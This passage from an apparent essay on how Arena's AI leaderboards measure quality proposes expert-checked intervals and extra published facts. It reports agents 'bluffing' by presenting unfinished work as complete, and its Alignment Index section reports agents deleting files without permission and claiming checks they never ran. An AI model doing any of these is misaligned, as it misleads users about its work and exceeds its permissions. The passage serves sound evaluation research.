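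These measures are closer to real work than a vote on two short answers, but users can still approve of bad work. Arena noticed that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks, and users approve 95% of the completed work. Users also approve 20% of the first agent's incomplete work and 50% of the second's, because the second agent bluffs. The overall approval rates are then 72.5% and 81.5%, so the bluffing agent leads by 9 percentage points even though both complete the same share of tasks.

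The session record also has gaps. An agent that avoids difficult commands will rarely need to recover from a failed one. The June post explains how Arena estimates each effect and its 95% interval, but it doesn't compare the five outcomes with an independent check of whether the work was right. Arena updated the signals on 18 November and introduced an Agent Arena Index. Engineers could check whether the work was right by running the code from a few hundred tasks for each agent. The correction by Lee and colleagues would then apply, with users' approval in place of the judge's verdict.

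Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, measures misconduct by AI agents (Arena, 2026). It compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions, and Arena reports that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A session record can show whether an agent ran a check, so false claims of this kind can be identified without asking for the user's opinion. To trust the whole index, a reader would also need to know how often a careful reviewer agrees with its labels and whether labeling errors are equally common for every model.

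Another way to test a ranking is to change a model's real performance and see whether its score changes. In November 2026, Arena reported that it had trained a model to build applications, using feedback only from agents that operated the finished applications. The model gained 50 Arena points. This suggests that scores for applications respond to how well they work, although the agents may also have rewarded layouts that people like.

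### What to print beside the interval

A leaderboard that has done some of these checks can print a second interval, for the quality that readers care about. Suppose experts relabel comparisons for 20 pairs of models, and the voters' leads differ from the experts' leads with a standard deviation of 30 points, after allowing for noise in both. On another pair, A leads B by 21 points with 50,000 votes. The standard error from voting is about 1.5 points, so the two intervals are

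$$\text{voters: } 21\pm1.96\times1.5\approx21\pm3,\qquad \text{experts: } 21\pm1.96\sqrt{1.5^2+30^2}\approx21\pm59$$

Readers could then see that voters clearly prefer A and that experts might well prefer B. With a lead of 200 points, A would be ahead in both intervals. The calculation assumes that the new pair resembles the 20 pairs the experts checked and that voters' errors don't favour either A or B. The relabelled pairs should therefore include close rivals as well as mismatches.

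Several other facts would cost a site little to publish:

| What to print | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim that the score supports, in one sentence | To see whether it covers their own use |
| Dates, languages, topics and number of distinct voters | To judge whether the votes come from people and tasks like theirs |
| The experts' win rates for the leading models, and how disagreements split | To see whether checking the facts changes the order |
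| Correlations with factuality and answer length, with the number of models | To see what else the scores follow |
| Results of planted comparisons, by type of error | To know which mistakes voters notice |
| The number of versions that the developer tested | To allow for selection |

Arena already provides some of this, including scores with and without style control and the optional factuality ranking. It also labels AutoEval scores as such until it has enough human votes. A similar label could show which claims about a score have been tested and when, since a 2024 check on GPT-4-Turbo is weak evidence about voters comparing two models from 2026.
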